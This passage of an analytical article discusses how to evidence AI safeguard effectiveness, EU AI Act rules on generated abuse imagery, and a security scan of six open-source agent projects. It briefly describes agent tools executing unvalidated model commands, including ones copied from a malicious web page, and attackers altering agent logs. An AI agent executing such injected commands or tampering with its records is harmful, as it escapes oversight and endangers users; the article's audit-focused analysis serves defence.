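The images proved that the safeguards had failed in those cases, but not how often they had succeeded. Suppose outsiders collect 10,000 forbidden images. The safeguards stopped half of the forbidden requests if users made 20,000, or 99.9% if users made 10 million, and only the provider knows how many they made. Either result might be unacceptable, given the harm each image can do. But the two would need different repairs, and a public claim that moderation "works" could refer to either.

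EU law will soon make such claims matter more. From 2 December 2026, amendments to Article 5 of the AI Act prohibit certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and any system where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider of the latter has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, list refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

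The recitals don't specify what would demonstrate this. A provider's own count of refusals would be weak evidence, because the provider could have invented or omitted entries. An outside test would be stronger, since the testers know how many forbidden requests they sent and can count the images that came back. Testing for child abuse material is legally delicate, but the recitals state that the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence for it. Even a good test would cover only the requests the testers thought of, on the version of the system they tested.

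### A scan of six open-source agent projects

There are far fewer checks of records from AI agents than from social media platforms. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct). The findings come from Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for known patterns of weakness without running the agent, so they are not checks of agent records. Agent Audit rated 269 of the findings as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence category.

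About 64% of the findings concern tools that accept input from the model without validating it. For example, a tool might run any command the model writes, including one copied from a malicious web page. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, since an attacker who can run commands may also be able to change the log. They treat the result as a lower bound on the problem and call the findings "security measurements, not direct auditability metrics".

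That caution is justified, because the findings are only loosely related to the quality of records. A project could validate every input but keep no log of denials, or have dozens of weak tools but still send an outside store a signed receipt for every call. The number of findings also depends on how much code a project has and how often the scanner raises a false alarm. Fewer than a quarter of the findings were in the highest confidence category. Six projects, some built mainly for research, can't represent the agents that companies run.

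Dai and colleagues found the gaps in SWE-agent's saved records by comparing real runs with an outside ledger. Agent Audit follows untrusted input into tools, inspects the configuration of tool connections and searches for exposed passwords and keys, but none of these techniques is designed to notice a missing record. To find out how well the other five projects record their agents' decisions, somebody would have to run them, trigger some denials and errors, and compare what happened with what each project saved.
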